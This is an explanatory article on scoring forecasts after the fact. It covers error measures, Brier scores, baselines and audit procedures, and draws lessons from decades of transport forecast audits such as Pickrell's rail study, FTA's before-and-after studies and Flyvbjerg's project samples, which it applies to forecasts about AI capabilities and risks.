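# Scoring AI forecasts after the fact: lessons from audits of transport forecasts

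## What it means to score a forecast after the fact

Retrospective scoring means comparing every recorded forecast in a defined group with what later happened, using a stated rule. Weather services have done it for more than a century. Transport researchers took it up in the 1970s, and some governments have since made it a routine part of funding railways and roads. Forecasts about artificial intelligence now bear on laws, company safety rules and investment, but people score them only occasionally, and often the forecasters do the scoring themselves.

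### What people forecast about AI, and who uses the forecasts

Some forecasts concern capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's forecasts of that number. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Other forecasts date a milestone. The same experts gave 2050 as their median year for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it comes this century, and the panel's superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Others estimate the risk of harm.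 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion before the end of 2050.

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for forecasts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers who sign it to sort severe AI risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to give its assumptions. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy. At least once a year, the developer then reviews whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The code does not list checking the previous year's estimate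 against events as part of that review.

The blog post *powerful predictions* describes other users of forecasts. The funder Open Philanthropy predicted the results of its grants and later checked its predictions. Anthropic's safety policy included informal forecasts of how much a model would improve between rounds of testing, and British, Dutch and EU policy documents cited trend research by the institute Epoch AI. The post's author found no other explicit citations of Epoch, though officials may well use forecasts without citing them.

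Some writing about the future of AI can't be scored. Civil servants use the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to stress-test policies. The office calls them "not predictions" and attaches no likelihoods, so no outcome could count against them. The document also makes a few predictions in passing, such as that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. But it gives no measure or number, so two honest readers in 2031 could disagree about whether that came true.

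### Why remembered hits and misses are not a score

People tend to judge forecasters by memorable cases, such as a breakthrough that somebody called early or a product that came ten years late. A guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, illustrates what this leaves out with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster said "rain" and it rained on 82 days (hits), said "rain" and it stayed dry on 38 (false alarms), and said "no rain" and it rained on 23 (misses). The other 222 days were dry, as forecast. Those days are easy to forget, but without them we couldn't calculate that the forecaster was right 83% of the time, or that always forecasting "no rain" would have been right 71% of the time, which makes 83% much less impressive.

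### Percent difference, bias and spread

Suppose planners forecast 10,000 daily riders for a new tram line and 5,000 turn up. The percent difference from forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, divided by the forecast:

(5,000 − 10,000) / 10,000 = −50%

A negative number means that less happened than the planners forecast. Some authors divide the gap by the outcome instead of the forecast. For the same tram line, the gap of 5,000 riders divided by the outcome of 5,000 is 100%, so they would say the forecast "overestimated ridership by 100%".

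Both versions appear in the literature, sometimes in the same paragraph. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) covers 210 projects. It reports that rail traffic was on average 51.4% below forecast and also that the forecasts were 105.6% too high, which are two ways of expressing the same finding. For roads, it gives traffic as 9.5% above forecast, or an underestimate of 8.7%. Specialists also make mistakes with these measures. The literature review in *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, from the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), correctly describes one set of toll roads in its text as carrying 23% less traffic than forecast, but its summary table lists the traffic as "underpredicted by 23%", which means the opposite. Anyone comparing two studies should first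 check whether each divides the error by the forecast or by the actual traffic.

Percent differences work for riders, dollars and time horizons, but not for dates. If a milestone was forecast for 2050 but reached in 2030, dividing the calendar years gives an error of only 1%, so timing errors have to be measured in years or months.

With more than one forecast, the errors need a summary, and a single average can hide most of what matters. Take two planning offices with five projects each:

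| Office | Percent differences from forecast | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −28, −29, −30, −31, −32 | −30 | 30 |
| B | −40, −25, −15, +35, +45 | 0 | 32 |

Office A has a large bias, meaning an average error in one direction, and hardly any spread, which is how widely the individual errors scatter around their average. Office B has no bias and a very wide spread. The two are about equally bad by the measure in the last column, but cutting office A's next forecast by 30% should bring it close to the actual figure. No such correction will help office B, whose forecasts should carry a wide range. Real data look like a mixture of the two. The road forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected had a small average error, yet half of the roads missed by more than 20% in either direction.

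Bias in this sense is a statistical property, so finding it does not show that anyone slanted the forecast. Researchers still disagree about how often people slanted forecasts.

### Scoring a probability

A statement such as "62% by 2050" can't be scored by percent difference from forecast, because the event will either happen or not. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The outcome is recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all the questions, and lower is better.

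Somebody who gave 10% to an event that then happens has a gap of 0.9 and pays 0.81. Somebody who said 50% pays 0.25, and would have paid 0.25 if the event had not happened. Had it not happened, the person who said 10% would have paid only 0.01. Confidence is cheap when it is right and very expensive when it is wrong. (Brier's own formula adds up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and its numbers are double those on the scale that most people now use for yes-or-no questions.)

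Brier worried about forecasters who play the scoring system and forecast something other than what they believe. The errors are squared so that forecasters gain nothing by doing this. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 100% to look decisive raises it to 0.30. In general, for a belief *q* and a stated probability *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

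A single outcome can hardly ever show that a probability was wrong. If it rains on a day given a 10% chance of rain, that is little evidence against the forecast. Over many forecasts, though, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. This is done by grouping the forecasts into bins, such as all those between 5% and 15%, and counting how many of the events happened. If about one in ten did, the forecaster is well calibrated in that bin. But a well-calibrated forecaster may know almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one.

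A forecast therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Its skill is its improvement over that rule, usually calculated as one minus the forecast's score divided by the baseline's score, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, which gives the forecasts a skill of about 0.55. However, the 30% rate was known only in hindsight. A forecaster using an assumed long-run rate of 20% would have scored 0.44, so the choice of baseline changes the skill slightly even here.

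The choice of baseline can change the score of an AI forecast a lot. A "no change" baseline for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is 1.5 hours, and almost any forecast of growth looks good against it. A "trend continues" baseline depends on which trend the auditor picks. The Government Office for Science puts METR's horizon at 50% success at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace from April, it would end the year near ten hours, about three times what the median expert expected. An auditor who picks the baseline after seeing the outcome can make the same panel look good or bad.

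Rare events cause a different problem. The rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. If no catastrophe comes, someone who said 0.08% scores 0.0000006 and someone who said 1% scores 0.0001. Although one thought the danger twelve times greater, both scores are nearly perfect and the difference between them is worthless as evidence.

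### The steps of an audit

Before calculating a score, someone has to decide what to include in the calculation. The procedures in the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* are a good model because the centre has had decades to encounter difficult cases.

1. Fix which forecast counts. Planners revise traffic forecasts for years, and AI panels answer some questions again and again. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the estimate that decision makers had when they decided to build. The hurricane centre sometimes issues a special advisory on top of the regular one for the same hour, and it scores the regular one.

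2. Keep it. A forecast archive is a dated store of forecasts and their assumptions. Until 2005 a special advisory overwrote the original in the hurricane centre's database; since then the centre has retained both.

3. Define the outcome. The ruling on what happened, which settles a forecasting question, is its resolution. (Meteorologists use that word for something else.) On the 2026 panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even that leaves room for argument, so the question turns on whether more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Small words matter here. The panel also forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026 the US government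 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already out.

4. Choose the date of comparison. Transport studies mostly use the first year of operation, which can be harsh on projects that need time to attract users. On Australian toll roads, according to a study that NCHRP summarises, the error shrank by 2.44 percentage points with each further year after opening. With AI milestones the difficulty is that an early arrival can be scored early while a late one keeps everybody waiting, so a first audit will contain too many surprises of one kind.

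5. Include every forecast of the group, or state the rule for leaving some out. The hurricane centre counts a forecast only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast went out and at the time it was for. Exclusions can matter a great deal in small groups. Flyvbjerg and colleagues set aside two German railways, out of 27 rail projects, as statistical outliers. With those two back in, average rail traffic is 39.5% below forecast instead of 51.4%. They print both figures, which is the right way to do it.

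6. Publish the forecasts, the outcomes and the errors, so that others can redo the sums. The hurricane centre puts out a report every year and keeps its error database open.

### Large samples and single cases

Auditors have gone about this in two ways, which NCHRP calls "Large-N" studies and "deep dives". A large-sample study takes many forecasts and asks the same few things of each, usually just the forecast, the outcome and some facts about the project. It can measure bias and spread, and show whether they differ by type of project, by agency or by the number of years ahead. One neat test comes from Odeck and Welde's work on Norwegian toll roads. They fit a line through the data,

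actual traffic = *a* + *b* × forecast traffic + random error,

and if the forecasts are unbiased, *a* should come out near 0 and *b* near 1. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.7, every 1,000 forecast vehicles would have brought about 700 real ones.

A large sample protects against being misled by a few famous failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed earlier, smaller studies, nearly all of which had concluded that traffic forecasts run too high. In a sample with ten to twenty times as many projects, the pattern held for rail but not for roads.

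A large sample of forecasts seldom shows why they went wrong. Most large-sample studies offer possible explanations without demonstrating any of them, as NCHRP concedes. A detailed study of one forecast can do better, because the auditor can redo the calculation with the actual value of each input in place of the assumed one. Andersson, Brundell-Freij and Eliasson did something close to this for eight Swedish national traffic forecasts made between 1975 and 2009. They took the actual figures for population, income growth, car ownership, fuel price and fuel economy, and used known elasticities (how strongly traffic responds to a change in each) to recalculate the forecasts. The typical error fell from 0.64 to 0.12, with the correction to fuel price making the biggest difference. So the models were mostly sound, and most of the error came from wrong assumptions about the inputs. The forecasts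 also beat a simple trendline, even though those made since the early 1990s generally predicted growth of about 1.5% a year when actual growth was about 0.8%.

A detailed study covers one case, which may not resemble any other. But enough detailed studies done to a common plan make a large sample, which is roughly how a researcher named Schmitt built a database of 65 American transit projects. For AI, a detailed study would mean going back to a forecast of, say, the 2026 time horizon and working out how much of the error came from wrong guesses about computing power or spending, and how much came from predicting the models' abilities from those inputs. This is possible only if the forecasters wrote their guesses down.

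## US rail transit: from one critical report to required before-and-after studies

Scoring of American rail forecasts began in 1976 with a professor's study of one railway. By 2001 a federal agency required such a study of every large transit project it helped fund, and in 2021 Congress repealed the requirement.

### Webber's study of BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco in 1972, in a region where most people drove. Webber, a planning scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *The BART Experience* that its backers hoped it would halt the decline of the old city centres, bring some order to the suburbs, free commuters from congestion and inspire other cities to copy it. According to NCHRP, Webber examined virtually all of the forecast assumptions and promised benefits. Webber (1976) concluded in *BART's Outcomes* that no accurate forecast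 of riders or revenue had supported the decision to build.

This was an early check. According to a report at the time in TR News, a transport research magazine, Webber accepted that BART was not yet fully running and would overcome its operating problems.

### The Pickrell report

Thirteen years later Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, examined ten projects in *Urban Rail Transit Projects* (1989). They were metros, light rail lines and automated "people movers" in nine urban areas, with forecasts from 1971 to 1987. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration, which had helped to pay for the lines, published the report.

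Local officials had weighed several options before they applied for federal money, and Pickrell wanted to know how good the forecasts behind their choice of rail were. *A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell, 1992) also describes this study design for eight cities. The results below are percent differences from forecast, as tabulated in *U.S. New Urban Rail System Performance* by The Public Purpose, an advocacy website.

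| Project | Riders | Construction cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, metro | −28 | +83 | +202 |
| Atlanta, metro | no figure | +58 | +205 |
| Baltimore, metro | −59 | +60 | no figure |
| Miami, metro | −85 | +33 | +42 |
| Buffalo, light rail | −68 | +61 | +12 |
| Pittsburgh, light rail | −66 | −11 | no figure |
| Portland, light rail | −54 | +55 | +45 |
| Sacramento, light rail | −71 | +13 | −10 |
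| Miami, people mover | −74 | +58 | +84 |
| Detroit, people mover | −83 | +50 | +47 |

Eight of the nine projects with a ridership figure carried less than half of the passengers forecast. On average, ridership on the nine was 65% below forecast. The Public Purpose prints 59%, which is the sum of the nine errors divided by ten, so it apparently counted Atlanta as having an error of zero. Construction cost 46% more than forecast on average. *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2020), by the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), as the agency is now called, gives a higher average overrun for the same report, 77% on nine projects. FTA's figure includes inflation, which probably explains the gap.

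Pickrell's main conclusion was about decisions. The errors were so large that, with accurate forecasts, officials might have chosen different projects.

The American Public Transit Association replied that it "strongly questions the motives and intentions" behind the report. Simon quotes this reply in *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* as a sign of how political the subject had become. In *Are They Fulfilling Their Promise?*, Pickrell said the aims were to find the sources of the errors and recommend improvements. But the article opens by quoting Paul Weyrich, a conservative activist who supported rail: "The phony cost estimates and even phonier ridership figures must stop."

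The ten projects still fell short of their ridership forecasts after more years of operation. In FTA's 2007 update, they carried on average 42% of the riders forecast, and none had exceeded 76%.

### Closer review of forecasts

FTA repeated the exercise in 2003 and 2007, with 21 newer projects each time. In the 2003 study, the projects cost an average of 21% more to build than estimated in early planning and 7% more than estimated at the time of the federal grant. In the 2007 study, those figures were 40% and 6%. Together, the 2007 projects cost $1.54 billion more than their grant estimates. Tren Urbano in Puerto Rico accounted for $948 million of that, and 12 of the 21 projects cost less than their grant estimates.

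FTA also began to inspect forecasts before funding projects. In the early 2000s it developed Summit, a program that let reviewers see what a city's travel model was doing and exposed many faults in those models. For costs, FTA and its contractors now carry out at least two risk assessments per project. *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example from Seattle. FTA knew from other projects that tunnels tend to run late and over budget, so it asked the transit authority to raise its tunnelling estimate, hold more money in reserve and push back the opening date. Local taxpayers or other non-federal sources must cover any overrun after the grant, so cities have a reason to ask for enough at the start.

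In its *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007), FTA promised annual reports to cities on the quality of consultants' estimates.

None of this explained past errors very well. In its 2007 comparison, FTA said inadequate documentation limited its ability to find their causes. The before-and-after study was meant to fix the documentation problem.

### How a before-and-after study works

FTA introduced the requirement by regulation in 2001, and Congress put it into law in 2005. It applied to large new lines and later to projects that add capacity to crowded lines. The 2012 transit law dropped the requirement for smaller projects, though FTA strongly encouraged studies of them.

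Before construction, the sponsor (the city, state or transit authority that builds the line) gives FTA a plan for collecting data. It then surveys the existing system to record how much service there is, who uses it, where riders start and finish their trips, how they reach the stop and why they are travelling. Without this survey, nobody could later separate new riders from people who used to take the bus.

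The sponsor also archives its predictions and the details behind them at two planning stages (in FTA's data, the start of preliminary engineering and the start of final design) and again at the federal funding decision (the grant agreement). Each set of predictions covers the project's physical scope, construction cost, level of service, operating and maintenance cost, and ridership.

Keeping all three sets matters because a project can look very different depending on which one the auditor uses. The Hartford busway in Connecticut cost $546 million, which was 4% less than the $567 million estimated at the grant agreement in 2011 but six times the $88 million estimated when preliminary engineering began in 2000. The choice of set also affects whether a project counts as early or late. GAO lists New York's Second Avenue Subway as opening 13 months early, in January 2017, but notes that FTA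 and the transit authority had agreed in 2015 to a later date. The subway opened 31 months after the date in the original agreement.

About two years after opening, once travellers are used to the line, the sponsor surveys its riders, usually in spring or autumn. Before 2012, sponsors used paper forms, which people on short trips struggled to finish before their stop, so long trips were over-represented. Interviewers with tablets have largely solved that problem. The sponsor then puts the forecast and the survey results into identical tables, by district, trip purpose and time of day, and looks for the groups of travellers for which they differ.

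The sponsor assesses its own project and writes the report, including the reasons for the differences and any lessons for other cities. FTA comments on the draft and publishes a summary. Sponsors generally finish the report within about five years of the project's opening, after they have received the funding. The law gives them some reason to care about the result, since an applicant whose last project matched or beat its cost and ridership projections gets a faster review of its technical capacity the next time it applies. However, this rewards cautious forecasts as much as accurate ones.

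A scheme like this takes a long time to produce results. In 2006, five years after the regulation, FTA told Congress in its first annual letter on the studies that it had not received any results.

### What the law requires now

The November 2021 infrastructure law removed both the specific requirement for before-and-after studies and the annual report to Congress on them, according to APTA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law Section-by-Section Analysis of the Public Transit Provisions* (2022).

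As of February 2026, Title 49 of the U.S. Code still requires an applicant for a large grant to submit a plan for checking its forecasts and to survey the existing system before construction. The plan must provide for recording the predictions, collecting data two years after opening and analysing whether the predictions match the data. But the law no longer requires the sponsor to conduct the study or identify reasons for any differences, as FTA (2022) shows in a marked-up copy of the old text. GAO must now identify those reasons as part of a review every two years.

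GAO has fewer completed studies to draw on than this suggests. When it reviewed eight recent projects in 2023, all still under the old requirement, only two had finished their before-and-after studies. The main recommendation of GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2025) concerns technical assistance for applicants.

It is also unclear whether the study is still required. The statute no longer requires it, but FTA wrote it into its own regulations in January 2013, and a change to the statute does not by itself repeal a regulation. FTA's web page *Before and After Studies of New Starts Projects* still said in May 2026 that federal law requires the study. That same month, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had amendments to a new transport bill in committee, so the rules could change again.

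### Did the forecasts get better?

On FTA's figures, they did. The table gives the results of its four studies for ridership.

| Study | Projects with a ridership forecast | Average percent difference | Within 20% of forecast | Forecast used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 (Pickrell) | 10 | −58 | 0 | 20 years ahead |
| 2003 | 19 | −33 | 6 | 20 years ahead |
| 2007 | 18 | −28 | 6 | 20 years ahead |
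| 2020 | 27 | −8 | 13 | opening year |

The bias has shrunk a great deal, but the spread is still wide. In the 2020 group, a light rail line in Houston carried 67% fewer riders than forecast, and one in Norfolk, Virginia, carried 59% more.

The studies in the table aren't fully comparable, though. The first three used forecasts for 20 years ahead. For the 2003 and 2007 studies, FTA staff extrapolated ridership to the target year, so the "actual" figures were partly forecasts too. The 2020 study used forecasts for the opening year, which are easier to get right, and FTA lists the shorter horizon as one reason for the improvement.

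Its project data allow a rough check, because 23 of the projects have forecasts for both the opening year and 20 years ahead. Ridership about two years after opening averaged 91% of the opening-year forecasts but only 55% of the long-range ones. Ridership on those lines could still grow, but it would have to rise by about a third just to match the 72% average in the 2007 study. Much of the jump between 2007 and 2020 may therefore come from comparing ridership with a different type of forecast.

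The cost figures have a similar weakness. In the 2020 study, 25 of 29 projects finished within 10% of their estimate at the grant agreement. None of Pickrell's projects finished within 10% of their estimates, but those estimates came from an earlier stage. Only seven of the 29 finished within 10% of their estimate at the start of preliminary engineering. The median overrun from that stage was 18%, and the average was 54%, mainly because of Hartford and a tunnel project in Pittsburgh. Those overruns are lower than the 77% in FTA's account of the Pickrell report, but the improvement is much smaller than when the 29 projects are measured from the grant agreement.

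The same forecasts can get different scores. FTA says 33% of the projects in its 2007 study came within 20% of forecast ridership. GAO, working from FTA's reports, puts the figure at 11%, which would mean that forecasts got worse between 2003 and 2007.

Schmitt's database of 65 transit projects, all built by 2011, provides evidence that does not depend on the 2020 study. Schmitt used it to test three common beliefs among planners: that newer forecasts are more accurate than older ones, that forecasts improve as a project gets closer to construction, and that small changes to a transit system are easier to forecast than large ones. NCHRP reports that only the first held up, and that the improvement was slow and uneven. All ten of Pickrell's projects were the first of their kind in their cities, while most later ones added to an existing network. If small additions are no easier to forecast,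 as Schmitt's third result suggests, this change in the mix of projects can't explain much of the improvement in FTA's figures.

### Did scrutiny cause the improvement?

Some researchers call the idea that Pickrell's criticism led to better forecasts the "Pickrell effect". There is a reasonable case for it. FTA could refuse funding, and it used that power to examine the models and found faults that cities then corrected. In the worldwide sample of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, where no single agency played this role, demand forecasts did not become more accurate over time.

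But FTA is judging its own work when it credits its reviews, and it also lists other causes, such as accumulated experience and better data on riders. No comparable group of American projects went without review, so nobody can cleanly separate these influences.

The before-and-after studies in particular arrived too late to explain much. The projects in the 2020 study opened between 2007 and 2015, and most had signed their grant agreements by the end of 2009, when hardly any before-and-after studies existed. If those studies had helped, later forecasts should have been more accurate. The average ridership error, ignoring sign, was 28% for the 16 projects with agreements up to 2009 and 25% for the 11 with later agreements, but a difference of that size means very little with so few projects.

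Newer results are mixed as well. Seattle and Charlotte, the two sponsors that had finished their studies when GAO reported in 2023, each found that ridership before the pandemic was about 30% below forecast. Seattle's model had left out the time it takes to walk to station entrances, and Charlotte's had overestimated how many riders park-and-ride stations and a university shuttle bus would bring. Ridership was about 21% below forecast on Denver's airport line and about 4% below on the Second Avenue Subway.

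FTA's biggest changes are too recent to show up in these numbers. In 2013 it began asking for a forecast of how many people would use the line if it existed today, which removes the need to guess future population and jobs. It also released STOPS, a standard forecasting program calibrated on completed projects. At least 85% of current projects use STOPS, but as of 2023 FTA had not evaluated its predictions. The pandemic will make evaluating them hard, since a forecast from 2015 can miss badly for reasons unrelated to the model.

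### Checking forecasts with smart cards

The pandemic also forced Charlotte to cancel its rider survey and use passenger counts from October 2019, which show how many people rode but not why. Where passengers tap a card at both ends of a trip, the ticketing system collects much of the information a survey would, and does so every day.

Card records from 2020 to 2025 allow a station-by-station comparison with the 2015 forecasts for Rotterdam's Hoekse Lijn, a railway that the city converted to metro. After a 12% correction for the pandemic, eight of the ten stations had between 9% and 40% fewer passengers than forecast. But people travelled further than the planners expected, and total passenger-kilometres were 18% above forecast.

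How much each cause contributed to the remaining error is less certain. In one estimate, about 30% came from how the model represented the network, 20% from outdated parameters, 10% from electric bikes, which were left out of the model, and 5% from wrong socioeconomic forecasts. That leaves more than a third unexplained. The card data also included trips to the beach, which on peak days produced up to 27 times the normal weekday boardings. A survey on an ordinary spring weekday would have missed them.

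## Large samples of projects and the dispute over why forecasts fail

Pickrell's ten projects were all urban transit lines in the United States, so nobody could tell whether the same pattern held in other countries or outside cities. Bent Flyvbjerg, then a professor of planning at Aalborg University in Denmark, and two colleagues tried to find out by collecting every project they could get data on. Their papers came to dominate the literature, and their explanation, that promoters and forecasters lie, started a dispute that continues today.

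### Costs of 258 projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared actual construction costs with the estimates at the time of the decision to build for 258 projects completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. Both figures are in constant prices, so inflation does not count as an overrun.

| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun (%) | Standard deviation |
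|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45 | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34 | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28 | 39 |

(The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also found no trend over time and concluded that estimates had not improved in 70 years. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they knew the year of decision for only 111 projects, and with errors this scattered, a statistical test could easily miss a modest improvement.

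### Demand for 210 projects

The demand study, published three years later, started with 485 projects for which somebody had compared forecast and actual traffic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected 275, 124 because earlier researchers had calculated the error in an incompatible way and 151 because they had adjusted the traffic counts. That left 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared traffic in the first year of operation with the forecast for that year.

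| | Rail, without two outliers | Rail, all projects | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 25 | 27 | 183 |
| Average percent difference from forecast | −51.4 | −39.5 | +9.5 |
| Standard deviation | 28.1 | 52.4 | 44.3 |
| Share missing by more than 20% | 84% | 85% | 50% |
| Share missing by more than 40% | 72% | 74% | 25% |

The road errors are large but occur in both directions. Traffic was more than 20% above forecast on 28% of roads and more than 20% below on 21%. In the rail sample without the outliers, no project had traffic more than 20% above forecast.

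Both outliers are lines in Karlsruhe, Germany, that attracted far more passengers than planned. Leaving them out makes rail forecasting look worse, and there is no sign that their data were wrong. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) lists removing outliers among examples of bad practice. By that standard, 39.5% is the better figure. It is also closer to the result from a later, larger version of the database. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) describes that version, which covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, including dams, power plants and buildings. In it, rail projects drew 34% fewer passengers than forecast on average and cost 40% more than estimated. Roads cost 24% more than estimated, and their traffic forecasts were fairly accurate on average.

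The demand study also found no improvement over 30 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had seen early results from FTA's 2003 study, which looked somewhat better than their own, but they thought the difference might be due to chance, which is possible with so few projects. But 25 railways spread over three decades can't rule out slow progress like the progress Schmitt found in the United States.

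The rail result is also not fully independent of the American one, because Pickrell's report is one of the sources for the sample.

### Assumption drag: Danish roads after the oil crises

The inaccuracy of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% in the second half of the 1970s to 55% in the second half of the 1980s. The roads carried far more traffic than planners had expected.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues explain this by "assumption drag", a term from Ascher's book *Forecasting* for the continued use of an assumption after the data have contradicted it. Forecasters calibrate their models on past traffic. In the 1970s, the two oil crises raised petrol prices while real wages fell, and Danish traffic declined for the first time in decades. The forecasters treated the decline as a lasting change and adjusted their models to fit. When the effects of the crises wore off in the 1980s, traffic boomed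 again, but the forecasts for roads opening at that time were based on the 1970s.

A small error in the assumed growth rate can cause this. Suppose a road carries 10,000 vehicles a day and planners assume no growth, but traffic grows by 5% a year. After nine years the road carries about 15,500 vehicles a day, 55% above forecast.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues inferred the cause from the timing. They do not report rerunning the Danish models with the true fuel prices and incomes, which Andersson and colleagues did for the Swedish national forecasts. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it would account for the Danish errors pointing in one direction even if nobody cheated. Statistical tests usually treat twenty forecasts from one country as twenty separate pieces of evidence, but those forecasts are not independent evidence if the forecasters share a wrong assumption.

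### The evidence for strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate slanting of a forecast to win approval or money. In the cost study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached this explanation largely by ruling out others. They argued that if overruns came from poor data and honest mistakes, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, but they did neither. Sincere optimism could produce a bias, but a whole profession was unlikely to miss it for 70 years. The remaining explanation was incentives, since a low estimate helps a project get built and the penalty for being wrong is usually slight.

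Both eliminations are weaker than they look. The Danish roads show that honest errors need not scatter around zero. Forecasters can learn from their errors only if somebody measures those errors and tells them the results, so they learn very little when a line takes ten years to open and nobody has kept the forecast.

The planning researcher Martin Wachs also found direct evidence of deliberate distortion when he interviewed American officials, consultants and planners who had worked on transit projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering the cost figures and raising the ridership figures for a project because a local elected official wanted it built. People have little reason to invent such confessions, so some forecasters certainly did this, but it is less clear how many. Wachs suggested that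 the practice was "nearly universal", although he studied a small number of cases and conceded that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

For the demand study, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues gathered the stated causes of forecast errors for 26 railways and 208 roads. *Geographical bias in traffic forecasts?*, by Næss, Flyvbjerg and Buhl, reports that "deliberately slanted forecasts" came up for 25% of the railways, or six or seven projects, and for none of the roads. This count is rough. Some of the statements came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data do not allow an exact separation. Since the sources include writings by Wachs and Pickrell, who already suspected slanting, part of the count may simply repeat their opinion.

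The contrast between rail and road fits the incentives. Cities often compete for rail money, and a high ridership forecast helps them win it. Formulas allocate most American highway money, so a state gains less by exaggerating. But rail and road differ in many other ways, and road costs also exceed their estimates by 20% on average.

Næss and his co-authors used road projects alone for a sharper test of the theory that planners slant forecasts to suit politics. If the theory is right, planners should understate traffic in big cities, where more cars are unwelcome, and overstate it in declining regions that hope a road will bring business. The European roads in the database did not show this pattern. The researchers say the theory could still hold, because road planners had hardly any strong incentive to make their projects look good until the late 1980s. That may be true, but once the results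 are known, it is easy to infer the incentives from whether the forecasts were biased.

The Channel Tunnel shows how hard it is to prove intent in a single case. In 1987 its owner, Eurotunnel, told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005). The estimate assumed that almost nothing would go wrong, so investors who took it for an average outcome were badly misled. We can't tell from the size of the overrun whether the directors believed the estimate.

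### The evidence for optimism bias

People with optimism bias overestimate benefits and underestimate costs and delays without meaning to deceive anyone. In the demand study, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how similar teams had fared, and recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish.

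Nobody on that team was using their forecast to compete for a grant. The expert knew the record of earlier teams but did not use it until asked. This weakens the argument that a profession would surely have learned from 70 years of overruns, since people can have the relevant experience and leave it out of their forecasts. The same idea underlies reference class forecasting, which corrects a forecast using the recorded errors of similar past projects. However, one team's story does not show how much of the error in railway forecasts comes from optimism.

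Flyvbjerg has changed emphasis. In 2002 he and his colleagues rejected optimism as a primary cause and blamed lying instead. In 2018 he and 13 co-authors named "behavioral bias", which covers both delusion and deception, as the root cause of cost overruns. The database had grown by then, but it still recorded estimates and outcomes, and delusion and deception can produce the same gap between them.

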